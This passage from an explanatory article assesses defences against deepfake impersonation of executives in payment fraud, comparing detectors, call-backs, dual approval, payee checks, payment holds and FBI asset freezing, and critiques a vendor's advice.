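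Detectors can also fail by flagging too many real videos. One older program in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' experiment caught 83% of the face swaps, far more than the human viewers did, but it also labelled 86% of the real videos as fake, so a finance department would have to switch it off.

Most detectors work on finished recordings, not during live calls. One alternative is to make the caller do something that is hard to fake, such as turning sideways or covering part of the face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes a trial of this approach in 108 live sessions, with six people, 24 impersonated identities and two face-swap programs. Some gestures helped little or not at all. The researchers also timed each caller's response, since a face swap adds a delay. When a fake caller was compared with a genuine one, timing alone identified the fake about 73% of the time, but a genuine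 caller who reacts slowly can look much like a fake by this measure.

Gesture tests, such as asking someone to put a hand over one eye, suit identity checks because an applicant who refuses doesn't get the account. A clerk would find it much harder to insist that the chief executive do this, and a criminal impersonating the executive could refuse.

### False alarms when fakes are rare

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms if almost every call is genuine. The voice detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the human players. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.) The detector's accuracy fell to about 84% on two families of voice generator, but the higher figure is good enough for an example.

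Suppose a company gets 100,000 calls a year, ten of them from fake bosses, and its detector correctly identifies 94.5% of both fake and genuine calls. It would catch nine or ten of the fakes, but it would also flag about 5,500 genuine calls, so only one alarm in about 580 would be real. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The company could make the detector less sensitive, but then it would miss more fakes.

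Running the detector only on calls in which somebody asks for a payment would be more sensible. If there are 500 of those a year, including all ten fakes, the detector will raise about 27 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in four will be real. The company could manage that, but it could also check all 500 requests by ringing back. At five minutes each, this would take about 42 hours a year, and it would catch any fake that the detector missed.

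### Payment checks that work against a perfect fake

In a call-back check, the employee rings the boss on a number from the company's own directory. The quality of the fake voice or face doesn't matter, because the second call doesn't go to the criminal. For a change to a supplier's bank details, the employee rings the contact already on file, not the one on the new invoice.

Under two-person approval, one employee enters the payment in the bank's system and another, with a separate login, releases it. The second employee hasn't been pressured by the faked boss on a call, so they may ask why the company is paying an unfamiliar recipient.

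Before a transfer goes out, the sender's bank can ask the receiving bank whether the account belongs to the person or company the sender named. Large British banks introduced this check in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. Transfers to other parts of the world often have no such check.

A company or its bank can also delay payments, for example by holding the first transfer to any new account for 24 hours. In the 2025 Singapore case, the finance director realised the day after paying that he had been deceived. A 24-hour hold might have let him cancel the payment without police in two places having to recover it. It would not help a victim who took a week to realise the boss was fake.

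### How criminals could get round the checks

A call-back fails if the criminal controls the number. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move someone's number to a new SIM card and then receives their calls. With a voice clone, the criminal could also answer as the boss. But this takes an extra step and seems to be uncommon. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2023, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise (BEC). A hacked chat account is a more likely weakness. An employee who "calls back" by messaging the boss on Teams or WhatsApp may reach the criminal instead. For large sums, it is safer to reach the boss in two separate ways, or to ask a colleague in the same building.

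Payee-name checks work better against false invoices than against fake bosses. A criminal who poses as a known supplier has to give the supplier's name with somebody else's account number, and the bank will notice the mismatch. A fake boss can order a payment to whichever company holds the account, so the name will match, which may even reassure the employee.

Two approvers give little protection if the criminal deceives both, as happened at Fideuram, or if the second relies on the first one's word. Suppose each approver would let through one fake request in five. If they check independently, both will miss only one in 25. If the same urgent message from the apparent boss sways them both, the failure rate could be close to one in five. The second approver therefore needs to make a separate call-back.

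A dishonest employee can weaken the checks, for instance by replacing the boss's number in the directory with the criminal's. Companies can limit this risk by having different people maintain contact details and approve payments. Two approvers working together could still steal the money, probably without needing a deepfake.

The most ordinary threat to these checks is a real boss who gets angry about delays. Staff shouted at for checking are less likely to check next time. The business school IMD argues that leaders must explicitly tell employees that they may question unusual requests, even from the chief executive, and that a delay won't harm their careers. In Page's article, the security consultant Jessica Barker makes much the same point and adds that staff should be able to report mistakes without fear of blame.

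A nervous clerk who is allowed to question a request still has to decide when to do so. A rule that requires a check on every payment above a set amount is easier to follow, because the clerk isn't accusing anyone of being an impostor. If the bank's system requires a second login to release a large payment, one employee can't send it alone, even if a furious boss demands it.

### Freezing the money afterwards

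If the checks fail, a victim can still get some of the money back by acting quickly. The FBI tells victims to ask their bank at once to recall the payment, and then to file a complaint with full details of the transfer. Its Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money, and can pursue it to a second bank if it has already been moved. For transfers abroad, the team works through the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FBI offices overseas and foreign police.

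The team did this 3,900 times in 2025 and froze 58% of the money it pursued. It froze $507 million in 3,574 cases within the United States. It also froze $172 million in 326 international cases, an average of about $528,000 each, so money sent abroad isn't always lost.

The 58% covers only the cases that the team took up, and frozen money isn't yet back with its owner, so it doesn't measure a typical victim's chance of recovering the money. The 3,900 cases also include other frauds, such as fake technical support. Even if all of them had been BEC cases, the team would have acted on at most 16% of that year's BEC complaints.

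The FBI team can sometimes succeed where victims' own efforts fail. In August 2025, home buyers sent over $449,000 to criminals who posed as their attorneys. The real attorneys tried without success to reach the receiving bank. When the team contacted the bank, the whole sum was still in the account.

The recall that saved the Oregon city government's $6 million began when the receiving bank contacted the city's bank to confirm that the wire was genuine, a check similar to a call-back. It did so because it had already frozen the account over an earlier fraud. This was partly luck, because if the criminals had used a new account, the receiving bank would have had no earlier fraud to make it suspicious.

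### NordStellar's advice

NordStellar recommends four main defences against deepfake fraud: staff education, dark-web monitoring, multi-factor login and network segmentation. Of these, it sells only dark-web monitoring, which Vakaris Noreika calls "a critical step".

Monitoring can help when the scam depends on breaking into an employee's mailbox. If it finds the stolen password before a criminal uses it, the company can change the password and keep the criminal out. But monitoring can't remove an executive's interviews from YouTube or stop a stranger from opening a WhatsApp account with the executive's photo. The criminals at Arup and WPP used public footage, so a search for leaked passwords would not have warned either company.

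Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. It is worth having because it makes mailboxes harder to hack, but it does not stop an authorised employee from logging in normally and sending money because a faked boss told them to. Criminals can also use deepfakes to get round it. Google Cloud describes attackers who imitate executives' voices on calls to company help desks to obtain login details.

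Network segmentation divides a company's systems so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. As NordStellar says, this limits the damage after a break-in, but a fake-boss payment fraud may not involve a break-in.

The advice on staff is better than the phishing trials might suggest, because Noreika doesn't only ask employees to spot fakes. He also wants them to feel safe raising an alarm and taking time to inspect a request, as IMD and Barker recommend. But NordStellar tells employees to "double-check" without explaining how. An employee who does so by studying the boss's face more closely, or by ringing the number in the message, may end up more convinced by the fake. The report doesn't mention a call-back rule, two-person approval or payment delays, all of which a company could introduce without buying anything from NordStellar.
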